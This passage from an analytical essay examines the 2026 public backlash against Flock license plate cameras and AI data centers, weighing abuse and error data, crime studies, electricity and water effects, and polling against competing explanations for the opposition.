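National coverage peaked in the summer. CNN reported on vandalism of the cameras on July 30, the Washington Post published its count of officers on August 2, and the New York Times ran a long report on August 10. De Dora and Villegas Bravo also mention a Florida man who became famous online for blocking a camera's view with a homemade sign. Anderson found a man in Crystal, Minnesota, doing the same with a sign taped to a roof rake. The man objected to paying taxes for cameras "at the end of my block."

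His complaint supports Selinger and Ramjee's point that the hardware gave people something nearby to object to. A man holding a sign in front of a camera is also easier to show on television than a database. But the order of events complicates their account. Some of the abuse was on record by 2022 and the immigration searches by 2025, and the cameras went up steadily throughout. The reporting, however, grew suddenly in 2026, much of it based on records that residents and journalists had gone looking for.

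### Counting the misuse

The Institute for Justice is a libertarian law firm that represents residents suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over plate readers. On August 12, it launched a database of plate reader abuse. The firm has an interest in finding abuse, but its entries link to the original reports, so anyone can check them. *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) gave a total of more than 140 incidents at launch. Two weeks later, *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) put the total at 170. By early December, the database held 279.

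The total includes stalking, wrongful stops, searches for other personal reasons, and rule violations such as keeping data longer than state law allows. Misuse is usually counted by officer, so three suspended officers in Little Rock count as three incidents, while one officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew, counts as one.

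The firm compiles its separate list of stalking cases from media reports and public records. In the spring of 2026, the headline count was at least 18. By mid-November the list had 90 entries going back to 2021, 39 of them dated before 2026. At least 21 of these older cases were therefore added after the spring. Much of the apparent surge came from people discovering, or at least cataloging, what officers had already done.

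Most of the 90 cases are allegations, though nearly all the officers faced criminal charges and lost their jobs, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026). Most of the cases first surfaced because a victim complained, and only a few through internal investigations.

That suggests the true number is higher, but it is hard to say by how much because officers often enter vague reasons in the search form. In Norfolk, the three most common reasons, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

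The number of recorded cases in a state may also depend as much on enforcement as on misconduct, since states that look for abuse and can prosecute it tend to record more of it. Jarrett reports that 57 of the 170 incidents in late August came from Georgia. Prosecutors there have charged several officers with a specific offense of misusing plate reader data, and some sheriffs' offices have audited their deputies' searches.

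### Wrongful stops and misread plates

An officer can follow every rule and still stop the wrong driver. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) found at least 27 mistaken stops between 2018 and July 2026 in media reports and court records. It counted only stops involving fixed cameras, not readers on patrol cars. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realizing the mistake. The list has since grown to 37 entries, at least eight of which describe an arrest or time in jail.

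Machine errors caused about a third of the original 27 cases. In Sherwood, Arkansas, a camera misread a digit, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. People caused the rest by entering the wrong plate, leaving a recovered car on a hotlist, or reading too much into a match. After an attempted carjacking, San Diego police searched for a red Alfa Romeo and found a different one that had been five miles away at the time, and one passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

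It is sometimes hard to tell who is at fault for a mistaken stop. In the summer of 2026, police in Minnesota stopped a motoring journalist in a Range Rover that the manufacturer had lent him. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* reproduces an account that traces the problem to a Los Angeles police report. Flock's system was flagging any of the manufacturer's cars with the same plate pattern as the one in the report, and police were tracking four other such cars around Minnesota that week. Flock said its system had worked correctly and blamed the police.

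Published error rates vary enormously, mainly because they are shares of different things.

| Error rate | Share of what | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 percent | Plates that pass a camera | Flock |
| Fewer than 9 in a million | Alerts, counting only errors that someone reported | Flock |
| 71 percent | 1,427 alerts over two years in Roseville, California | Roseville police |
| A third or more | Traffic stops that followed an alert in Oak Park, Illinois | Oak Park's oversight board |

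The first and third figures can both be true. Suppose a million cars pass a town's cameras and ten of them are on a hotlist. At 93 percent accuracy, the cameras catch about nine of the ten and misread about 70,000 plates. Nearly all of these misreadings match nothing, but if one in 3,000 happens to match a wanted plate, police get about 23 false alerts. Then 23 of 32 alerts, or 72 percent, are wrong, even though the cameras read most plates correctly. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a system searches a very large group for a very small one.

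The Roseville figure should not be generalized to all of Flock's alerts, because it comes from one city and the company now has stricter matching rules. Still, the roughly 1,000 misreads in Roseville alone are hard to reconcile with a rate of fewer than nine errors in a million. A false alert does no harm if the officer compares the plate with the photo before stopping the car. The Oak Park figure is more worrying because police had already stopped those drivers before releasing them because of bad data.

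### The case for the cameras

Police leaders mostly defend the cameras by citing cases in which the technology helped. Jeff Potts, who heads the Minnesota Chiefs of Police Association, told Anderson that plate readers can be very helpful. Police credit them with finding stolen cars and missing people, and with helping in the manhunt for the man who tried to assassinate Donald Trump in September 2024.

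The best-known general defense is Lehman's *In Defense of Flock*, which The Atlantic published in August. Lehman is a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. In the passages Saul quotes, Lehman argues that cameras reduce crime in two ways. Police catch more offenders, who then can't commit further crimes, and other people are deterred because they expect to get caught. Lehman thinks a higher chance of arrest can replace a harsher sentence, so police with good tools can be less severe. He accepts that officers may abuse the system, but thinks this calls for regulation and that removing the cameras would be foolish.

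*A cop's case for Flock*, written by a police officer in Works in Progress, stresses that an alert doesn't identify the driver, so an officer looking for a wanted felon still has to establish who is driving before stopping the car. That legal limit didn't protect several of the drivers in the wrongful-stop cases.

The political commentator Richard Hanania has also written about Flock, and a libertarian argument on his site goes further than Lehman's. According to this argument, if an officer has a right to stand on a public street and write down license plates in a notebook, the officer must also have a right to do it efficiently. Coin Center replies that the comparison fails once there are cameras on every corner, AI searches and sharing across jurisdictions. This is the same point about obscurity, that a harmless right may not stay harmless once it becomes easy to use.

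Other defenders think the public is overreacting. *Stop Freaking Out About Flock* (2026), in the Manhattan Institute's magazine *City Journal*, calls the reaction "a classic moral panic." According to Stanley, Flock's chief executive has accused critics of wanting to "normalize lawlessness." The moral panic claim has some merit, since a list that grows from 18 cases to 90 in a few months can make old misconduct look like a sudden rise in crime. But a moral panic usually depends on exaggerated or imaginary threats, and many of these cases ended in criminal charges.

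Not everyone at the Manhattan Institute dismisses the critics. *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026), published in the institute's magazine *City Journal*, supports police technology but repeats a warning from the National Policing Institute that departments are adopting AI tools far faster than they are adding safeguards.

### The evidence on crime

Lehman's answer to whether the cameras really reduce crime is "probably." The most important study is a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, which compares 216 agencies that installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with 3,108 that did not. West, who works for the Institute for Justice, summarizes the results over the first 12 months:

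- Vehicle thefts fell by 11 percent.
- Vehicle theft fell by 5.2 percent relative to other property crime.
- The arrest rate for vehicle theft rose by 15.9 percent.
- Police found recovered cars about seven hours sooner, but there was no overall improvement across all stolen cars.

Flock gave the researchers its installation data. Flock Safety's *Independent study* denies that the company paid for the research or influenced it.

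The arrest figure is the weakest of these, because arrests began rising in the three months before the cameras arrived. The increase is also small in absolute terms. American police make an arrest in 8.2 percent of reported vehicle thefts, so a 15.9 percent increase would bring the national rate to 9.5 percent.

The fall in thefts is more impressive, but it may not be due to the cameras. If vehicle theft fell by 11 percent but its ratio to other property crime fell by only 5.2 percent, other property crime must also have fallen, by roughly 6 percent. The cameras may have deterred burglars and shoplifters, or crime may have been falling in those cities for other reasons. The agencies that bought Flock cameras also served bigger populations than the rest and started with more vehicle theft and lower arrest rates. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) concludes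 that the paper did not demonstrate a causal effect. In City Journal, the researchers say only that the cameras "are associated with" the reduction.

They also complain that there is little earlier research. The best of it is two randomized experiments from more than ten years ago, which tested license plate readers on patrol cars instead of fixed cameras. In the first, police took the readers to places where car theft was common, and the researchers detected no effect on theft.

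Lehman cites two other studies, from 2017 and 2019, as suggestive evidence for the cameras. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes the studies less favorably. One analysis in the 2017 study found that violent crime had gone up, and its researchers called their results mixed. The 2019 study covered a large network of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina, where police seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies in areas with more cameras. But once the researchers accounted for differences between the cases, they could not distinguish the improvement from chance.

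The defenders' favorite example is San Francisco, which has about 500 plate readers. NPR's *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026) found that car thefts there fell by almost 59 percent and break-ins by more than 82 percent between the first eight months of 2022 and the same months of 2026. But even if the 11 percent estimate is entirely causal and applies to San Francisco, the cameras would explain less than a fifth of the fall in thefts.

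Flock's own claims are larger and less reliable. Flock employees claimed in a study that the cameras were instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Two academics oversaw the study, and one later said he "would have done things much differently," according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. In 2025, Oak Park's oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation there since 2022.

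Fixed plate readers probably reduce car theft somewhat, while the evidence on violent crime is too weak to support a conclusion.

### Whether the benefit "pales"

Selinger and Ramjee write that the promised safety benefit "pales in comparison" to the documented abuse and errors, but they haven't shown that the actual harms outweigh the benefits. If the 11 percent estimate is causal, the cameras would prevent 110 car thefts a year in a city that would otherwise have 1,000. The Institute for Justice has found 279 incidents nationwide over several years. On a simple count, the benefit would be much larger than the documented abuse.

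A simple count isn't a fair comparison either. It leaves out undiscovered misuse, and it treats a month in jail as equivalent to a stolen car, which few people would do. An incident database also can't measure what many critics consider the main harm, which is that the police keep a record of where everyone drives.

The claim is more plausible as a description of how the public sees the cameras' benefits and abuses. Nobody knows that a camera kept their car from being stolen, but a couple held at gunpoint know what happened to them and may have a video of it. The abuse can therefore outweigh the benefit in people's minds even if the cameras do more good than harm.

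### What the polls found

The largest poll, a YouGov survey of 20,000 people across the United States, found that 46 percent opposed police license plate cameras and a smaller share supported them, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026). TechCrunch reported the survey on August 28, 2026.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked about Flock cameras by name in a survey of 1,000 registered voters, with extra interviews among minority groups, from September 10 to 14. Sixty-one percent had heard about the cameras, compared with 48 percent who had heard about upcoming cuts to Medicaid. Sixty-two percent were concerned about the cameras, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Opponents of police use outnumbered supporters by 23 points, or about 53 percent to 30, with 17 percent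 unsure. MAGA Republicans were the only partisan group in which more people supported the cameras than opposed them, by 46 percent to 40.

Navigator also found that 55 percent agreed fighting crime should not require "putting everyone under constant surveillance." That wording makes it easy to agree, so the result deserves less weight than the plain question about support.

Its question about people's reasons is more useful. Respondents picked their top three concerns from a list of eight. About a third chose each of these: collecting information on people not suspected of a crime, collecting it without consent, and letting the government track people's daily movements. Fewer than a quarter chose stalking, and women were about as likely to choose it as men. This doesn't fit well with the idea that concrete harms move people more than abstract ones. Stories about stalking got the cameras into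 the news, but once people had heard of the cameras, they worried more about everyone being recorded.

Data for Progress, another progressive pollster, has the only figures here that show change over time. Carbonaro reports in *How Flock Cameras Could Hit Home Sales* that 41 percent of likely voters had an unfavorable view of Flock cameras in August and 52 percent did in September. The share who hadn't heard enough to have an opinion fell from 37 percent to 24 percent over that month.

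If both sets of figures come from the same question, opposition seems to have grown mainly because more people formed an opinion, and most of those who did disliked the cameras. Among voters with an opinion, the unfavorable share barely changed, from 65 percent in August to 68 percent in September, so few supporters appear to have changed their minds. This is only suggestive, because the pollster did not necessarily interview the same people twice, but it fits the explanation that many Americans had barely heard of Flock better than the explanation that they had come to accept it as normal.

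None of these polls was taken before the summer of 2026, so they can't settle what people thought during the quiet years.

### Opposing the cameras but keeping them

Police1's *Survey* (2026), published September 9 on the news site for police officers, found that 54 percent of respondents opposed the use of plate readers, but nearly 60 percent wanted to keep existing programs. Many also said additional safeguards would make them more supportive.

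If 54 percent of respondents oppose the cameras and about 60 percent would keep them, at least 14 percent hold both views. That is at least a quarter of the opponents.

One explanation is that people treat existing cameras as the baseline, so they may see installing cameras as a loss of privacy but removing them as a loss of safety. If so, normalization continued even during the revolt. Police departments would also have a strong reason to install cameras before holding a debate, since some residents who would have voted against installing them would not vote to remove them.

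The safeguards suggest another explanation, one that doesn't rely on the psychology of baselines. Someone can, without contradiction, oppose how police use plate readers now and prefer to fix the program rather than end it. People may also trust their own police department but dislike the idea of a national network.

A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by describing the same camera program, with the same safeguards, to two random halves of a sample. The pollster would ask one half whether a town without the program should adopt it, and the other half whether a town that already has it should keep it. If the baseline matters, noticeably more people would support keeping the program than adopting it.

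Until someone does that, the survey is a reason to doubt that most opponents want the cameras removed. Saul finds the networks dystopian and was thrilled by the public anger, but he predicted in August that Americans would probably accept the networks with a few restrictions.

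## How data centers became a public issue

Northern Virginia has had many data centers for decades with little protest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion column that attributes the later backlash to misinformation and social panic. Governments mostly welcomed the industry. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia, describes more than a decade in which public opinion, where it existed, was largely favorable and tax codes rewarded construction. The shift from little protest to backlash could mean that people are now overreacting or that the data centers themselves have changed.

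### Bigger sites in smaller places

The new sites are much larger. An AI data center can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest ones under construction will need 20 times that, according to the German broadcaster DW. Data centers of all kinds used about 4.4 percent of American electricity by 2026, up from 1.9 percent in 2018. Fortune (2026) reports that the share could reach 12 percent by 2028.

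Data centers are also increasingly being planned for rural areas. The Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Emmet Penney, an energy researcher at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, told the climate and energy news site Heatmap that city dwellers are used to constant change, while in a rural place "any change stands out." In New Florence, Missouri, a town of fewer than 1,000 residents, Google plans a $15 billion data center and Amazon has proposed another directly across from it. Heatmap reports that people in and around the town sued the county to stop Amazon's.

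People who live near data centers may have to put up with noise from the cooling equipment. Some operators can't get enough power from the grid and generate their own, often with gas turbines, which researchers at Caltech say tend to worsen local air quality. The buildings also take up land that many voters would rather leave undeveloped. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a survey in which 56 percent of people planning to vote Democratic and 44 percent of those planning to vote Republican preferred leaving a site undeveloped to having a data center on it.

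Residents also object to how officials approve the projects. In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker asked the legislature to regulate the industry's nondisclosure agreements, which can keep a town from learning who wants to build there. Tax breaks add to residents' suspicion. Georgia estimates that it lost $2.5 billion to data center tax breaks in one year, according to the research group Good Jobs First.

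In July 2026, a poll by ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, found that 77 percent of registered voters were concerned about deals made without public input, the same share as were concerned about higher electricity bills (*Data Center National Polling*, 2026). The poll is a poor guide to which concern matters most, because all six concerns it tested scored between 73 and 77 percent, apparently because people will agree with almost any complaint about data centers when asked.

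### The effect on electricity bills

Electricity was getting more expensive before the AI boom. The average national price rose 21 percent between November 2020 and November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. Utilities were paying to maintain and upgrade an aging grid, and in the West they were also paying for wildfire insurance and to bury power lines.

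Data centers have since raised electricity prices in a few areas, most clearly in PJM, the power market that covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. One reason is that a large data center may need new transmission equipment, and the utility that builds it can spread the cost over all its customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects from 2024 in seven PJM states that were solely to connect data centers. They cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 percent of that went into charges that every retail customer pays, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

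The seven states have a little over 60 million people, so the total comes to about $70 a person, which utilities normally collect over many years. Virginia's projects cost $1.9 billion, or more than $200 a resident if Virginians paid for all of it. These sums cover only one year of projects and leave out any increase in the price of power. Even so, they are too small to explain a doubled household bill.

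Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in residential areas with data centers. Household bills would rise by less, because wholesale power is only part of what they cover. Bove adds that in most of the country, extreme weather and utilities' capital spending have probably affected prices more than data centers have.

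Public opinion has moved much further than this evidence. In August 2025, 28 percent of the voters Heatmap polled blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices. By May 2026 more than half did, and data centers had gone from near the bottom of a list of about a dozen causes to the top. The result was similar across the country. The West was the only region where another cause, the oil and gas industry, got more blame, and the difference was one percentage point. If people had based their answers on the actual effect on their bills, those in PJM states should have blamed data centers far more than everyone else did.

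A resident of Oneonta, New York, gave a typical account at a public event in August 2026. His utility bill had risen from about $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026, and he said the state's data centers were affecting bills. Some of the increase may have come from air conditioning, since October is mild and July is hot.

Blaming data centers for past increases in bills is a mistake in much of the country, but people have better reason to worry about future increases. Market experts told Heatmap that the higher prices will spread as construction continues unless regulators protect residential customers.

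### The effect on water

American data centers consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, triple the 2014 figure, according to Fortune. That is about 50 gallons per American, less than a typical person uses at home in a day. By 2030, AI could need as much water as 6 to 10 million Americans, or 2 to 3 percent of the population, use at home. The total is higher if it includes water used by the power plants that supply them, but data centers are still a minor user nationally.

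Data centers can be major water users locally. A large one in a dry county may strain a small town's supply, depending on how it cools its computers. National totals don't show this local strain.

The Caltech researchers think misleading early reporting may have exaggerated the public's concern about water, but they consider the concern about electricity justified. Penney compares water with nuclear waste, which opponents of nuclear power made a central issue although it was minor relative to the technology's benefits. Concern about water seems widespread but not especially strong. In the ARI poll, 74 percent were concerned about heavy water use, but in Caltech's survey only 27 percent picked it as their major concern.

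### How opinion changed in a year

Heatmap has asked registered voters the same question since August 2025, so its polls are the best evidence of change. After explaining that data centers house the servers behind the internet, apps and AI, the pollster asks, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" At first, 44 percent were in support (43 percent in some reports) and 42 percent were opposed. In February 2026, 28 percent were in support and 52 percent opposed, and by May, 21 percent were in support and 71 percent opposed. In August 2026, 75 percent were opposed, and more than 60 percent were strongly opposed.

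Support fell by 16 points between the first two polls, while opposition rose by only 10, so the share with no view grew from 14 to 20 percent. By May that share had dropped to 8 percent and opposition had risen another 19 points. Heatmap polled different people each time, but it looks as if many supporters became unsure first and then turned against data centers. Opposition to Flock, by contrast, seems to have grown in late summer mostly among people who previously had no opinion. Support for a nearby data center fell by more than half, so many people must have changed their minds, though their earlier support may not have meant much because they were judging a hypothetical building.

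President Trump's February State of the Union address can't explain the first drop, because Heatmap conducted that month's poll before the speech. The address may have contributed to the second drop by telling a national audience that many Americans feared data centers could unfairly raise their electricity bills, although Trump was trying to calm those fears by promising that technology companies would pay for new power plants.

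Two other pollsters found large changes in opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Politico's *Poll* (2026) put opposition to a data center within three miles of home at 28 percent in January and 50 percent in October.

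The level of opposition at any given time is much harder to determine. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May 2026, reported 71 percent opposed in telephone interviews from March 2 to 18, only a few weeks after Heatmap had found 52 percent. In the same Gallup survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Gallup told respondents that the data center would support AI, which might have put some people off. Just as important, only 3 percent of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion, compared with 20 percent of Heatmap's. The two results would match if nearly all of Heatmap's undecided voters had leaned against data centers when pressed.

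A poll by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI companies, is harder to reconcile with the others. In May 2026, it found that 38 percent of registered voters favored a data center near their home and 34 percent opposed one. Heatmap's poll of registered voters that month found twice as much opposition. Even if everyone who took neither side in Milltown's poll had been against a data center, opposition would have been only 62 percent. The firms recruited people differently, and Milltown oversampled five states with current projects, but neither fact obviously explains the gap.

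| Poll | Interviews | Where the data center would be | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Near where you live | 44% | 42% |
| Heatmap | February 2026 | Near where you live | 28% | 52% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | In your area, to support AI | 27% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | Near your home | 38% | 34% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | Near where you live | 21% | 71% |
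| National Security Institute | Published June 2026 | In your local area, to support AI | Under 20% | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June and July 2026 | In your area | 14% | 61% |
| Heatmap, via NationofChange | August 2026 | Near where you live | At most 25% | 75% |

Most polls from the second half of 2026 fall within this range. A Fox News poll from the summer found that opponents outnumbered supporters by 40 points, according to Heatmap. In late August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that a smaller share, 51 percent, called new data centers bad for the country. The difference suggests that some people accept data centers as long as they are somewhere else. Rasmussen Reports published *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* in late November, after the midterm elections.

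The University of Virginia researchers also asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. The question was hypothetical, and respondents had a reason to name a high price. Still, the answers suggest that most of this group would accept a data center for a large enough rebate, though a sizable minority would not.

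### Party and age

Majorities in both parties oppose local data centers, with Democrats the most opposed. Gallup's (2026) figures add up to 75 percent of Democrats, 74 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans opposed. The parties differ more in intensity, with 56 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans strongly opposed. Annenberg found 69 percent of Democrats, 53 percent of independents and 54 percent of Republicans opposed. The University of Virginia project, like Gallup, found opposition highest among Democrats and lowest among Republicans. In the Fox News poll, Republican men and MAGA voters were about evenly split on data centers. Similarly, MAGA Republicans were the only partisan group that leaned in favor of Flock cameras.

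Opposition varies less consistently with age. In Gallup's March survey, 74 percent of adults under 35 and 69 percent of those 55 and older were opposed, a difference too small to mean much. Annenberg found a larger gap in the summer, when 70 percent of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and older. Young adults were also the most opposed in Heatmap's May poll, and 67 percent of them blamed data centers "a lot" for electricity prices, compared with 44 percent of people over 65. Young people are usually more open to new technology, but they also tend to have less money for bills. The polls don't show whether that explains their opposition.

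### Living near one makes little difference

A harm can become salient through direct experience, such as hearing cooling fans through a bedroom window, or through the media, such as reading about the fans or seeing a campaign advertisement about them. Selinger and Ramjee's explanation could work with either, but direct experience should make people who live near data centers object much more than those who don't.

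Pew found that living near a data center has little effect on what Americans think of the facilities, as Bove notes. About 38 percent live within five miles of one, according to Pew's April 2026 report, and their views of the effects on energy costs, jobs and the environment are similar to those of people who live farther away.

Opposition is also nearly as strong in cities as in rural areas. In August 2026, opponents outnumbered supporters by 63 points in rural areas and by 60 points in cities, according to Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026). The difference between rural areas and cities would probably be larger if people were mainly responding to construction near them, since most planned sites are rural. Local conditions may have mattered more at first. In February, opponents led by 20 points among rural Republicans but by only 8 among other Republicans.

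Many people don't know whether there is a data center near them. In the Milltown poll, 23 percent thought there might be one near their home, including 8 percent who were sure. If "near" means within five miles, at least 15 percent of Americans live near a data center without suspecting it. Respondents may have had a shorter distance in mind, but even a very large building can apparently go unnoticed, perhaps because it looks like a warehouse.

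The poll asked people whether they knew of a data center nearby, not where they lived, so news reports were wrong when they said, as they often did, that only 8 percent of opponents live near one. Axios applies the 8 percent to opponents, while part of Bove's article applies it to everyone surveyed. If both are right, opponents are no more likely than other people to know of a data center nearby, which would fit Pew's finding.

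The five-mile measure, however, is too broad to isolate the people most affected by noise and fumes, who live much closer to the site. A circle with a half-mile radius has one-hundredth the area of one with a five-mile radius, so if people were spread evenly, about 1 percent of those within five miles would live within half a mile. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January, and a sample of that size would include about 30 of these closest neighbors. Even if all of them were furious, the result would barely change. The finding therefore shows that close neighbors are too few to account for national opinion, but not that data centers are easy to live next to.

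### What people hear about data centers

People's opinions of data centers are more closely related to how much they have heard about them. In the January survey, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026). The difference may partly reflect people who already dislike data centers reading more about them. But only a quarter of adults had heard a lot by then, and another quarter had heard nothing, so news coverage could still change many people's opinions over the following months.

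CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found that most Americans felt in June that they didn't know a lot about data centers, and that this unfamiliarity added to their unease. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true if people have heard a good deal about the harms without learning much about how data centers work.

Much of what voters hear about data centers is negative. According to Heatmap, Politico found more than 100 campaign advertisements that mentioned data centers in the 2026 elections, and none was favorable. The industry has run its own campaign in at least eight states, including a Texas advertisement with more than 12 million views on YouTube, but opposition kept rising. The campaign websites listed no contact details, and a reporter needed considerable research to establish that the industry's main trade group was behind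 them.

Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026, while Americans' expectations of AI barely changed. General dislike of AI doesn't explain the timing of that rise very well, so something had made people think worse of data centers in particular.

People feel a higher electricity bill directly every month, but the bill doesn't show how much of the increase is due to data centers. People have to learn that from someone else, which would explain why they blame data centers even in regions where data centers have had little effect on prices.

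Few people can have been reacting to a data center they had seen, so the visibility of the buildings can't be the main cause of the opposition. If salience is behind it, most of that salience must come from news, social media, politics and people's bills. This doesn't refute Selinger and Ramjee, because a news story can make a distant harm feel close. But it does mean that building data centers farther from homes would help the neighbors without doing much to change national opinion.

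### Cameras on one's own street

Flock cameras are far easier to come across than data centers. The country has roughly 25 to 30 of them for every data center, and they stand where people drive every day. The Minnesota man with the roof rake objected to a camera at the end of his block.

News coverage was still essential, because drivers couldn't tell from the cameras how police used the records. Once they knew, seeing the cameras on their way to work could remind them of it. Direct experience and news coverage can reinforce each other in this way, keeping an issue on people's minds. Selinger and Ramjee's point about visible hardware therefore fits Flock much better than it fits data centers.

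Flock cameras are spread very unevenly, so a pollster could test this by comparing people who have heard the same amount about Flock but live in places with many cameras or few. If people in places with more cameras aren't more opposed, then opposition to Flock is also mostly a response to the news, and the cameras have mainly given people a target for it.

The difference could also affect how long opposition to each lasts. Concern that depends on news coverage may fade when the coverage does, while cameras remain in place. But people can get used to a camera they pass every day, and high electricity bills, whether or not data centers caused them, arrive every month.

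## Competing explanations for the opposition

Selinger and Ramjee use salience to explain why people stopped tolerating the cameras and the data centers. Most other commentators have asked what people are really angry about. Some think people are angry at the tech industry, which the cameras and data centers only symbolize. Others think people object to data centers because of what they believe the centers do.

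### Anger at the tech industry

People who resent AI, or the companies that build it, have few ways to act on that resentment. Towns don't hold hearings on whether to release a chatbot. A proposed data center gives these people something physical to oppose and sometimes stop, according to *The left and right agree on one thing*, a podcast introduction by The Verge's editor, Nilay Patel. He calls data center construction "a proxy for the public's feelings about AI." Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, makes much the same argument in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). He thinks the underlying fight is over whether democratic institutions or a handful of companies will control AI.

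Amanda Marcotte applies the idea to Flock in Salon's *The Flock uprising is just the beginning*. She sees the cameras as having become a symbol of tech billionaires who want a surveillance state. This would explain why so many people cheer the vandals. Smashing a camera won't stop the surveillance, since the cameras get replaced, but it shows that powerful companies depend on physical equipment that anyone can reach.

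Jacob Richards, writing in the Colorado Times Recorder (2026), finds the same anger on the right. When a conservative Colorado site published an article in favor of Flock, its readers attacked it on Facebook. One called himself "MAGA Red" and a supporter of the police but said the surveillance state had gone too far. Tucker Carlson gave $1,000 to the legal defense of a man accused of destroying 13 cameras in Virginia. Richards belongs to an activist group that opposes private equity takeovers of power grids, so he is partly describing his own side. His claim that surveillance drives much of the demand for data centers is doubtful, since plate readers seem to need little computing.

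Brian Merchant's *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses* (2026) adds Meta's camera-equipped glasses to the list of targets and describes a single mass opposition to big tech. Will Bunch's Philadelphia Inquirer column *Fighting AI and Flock, today’s Luddites are the revolutionaries we need* also describes the two movements as merging.

The best evidence for this view comes from Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). In June 2026, 52 percent of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 percent said the opposite. In 2019, only 35 percent had chosen Big Tech. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House can't account for the difference. But the poll doesn't show how much of the increase over those seven years came just before the protests.

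David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, argues more narrowly that people object mainly to the sneaky way officials introduced both technologies. Cities sign nondisclosure agreements with data center developers, and some police departments bought plate readers with money meant for something else. Dayen cites a Mother Jones count of 19 agencies in ten states that spent nearly $1 million from opioid settlements on plate readers. Texas added a $1 fee to auto insurance to fight the theft of catalytic converters, then put $30 million of the proceeds toward 3,200 Flock cameras along state highways. If Dayen is right, people should object much less to the same project when it follows an open debate and a vote.

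Many voters feel they aren't being consulted about data centers. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, a poll for the environmental advocacy group Climate Power, 55 percent agreed that data centers will be built regardless of local input, while only 27 percent thought communities would have a say.

Selinger and Ramjee accept much of the populist explanation. They think it captures a sense, shared by opponents with very different goals, that people with too much influence are imposing AI on them. But people who resent the tech industry could have turned against many other products, including chatbots. Instead, daily AI use among voters rose from 11 to 18 percent in the year before the June poll, according to Fox News.

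### Concern about the data centers themselves

Andy Masley suspects that commentators keep reading their own politics into the backlash. In an August 2026 blog post, *I think the data center backlash is mostly about data centers*, he argues that people are reacting to claims about water, power and local harm, many of which he considers wrong. He worries about dangerous AI himself and says he would find it more satisfying if the public secretly did too. He admits his conclusion is convenient for him and that he could be quite wrong.

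Masley argues that people don't oppose data centers to punish tech companies, because they dislike the companies much less than the buildings. Only 5 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7 percent of Microsoft and 8 percent of Amazon. The figure for Meta is 22 percent, but people who like the company still outnumber those who don't by 13 percentage points. By Masley's figures, opponents of data centers outnumber supporters by about 60 points.

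If people opposed data centers to hurt the companies behind them, they should also oppose those companies' other buildings. Blocking an Amazon warehouse would hurt Amazon more directly than blocking a data center, yet warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the cited polling. The same polling suggests that AI or technology makes some difference. A computer chip plant drew 11 points more opposition than an ordinary factory, and an AI data center was less popular than a traditional one. But traditional data centers were also less popular than most other buildings.

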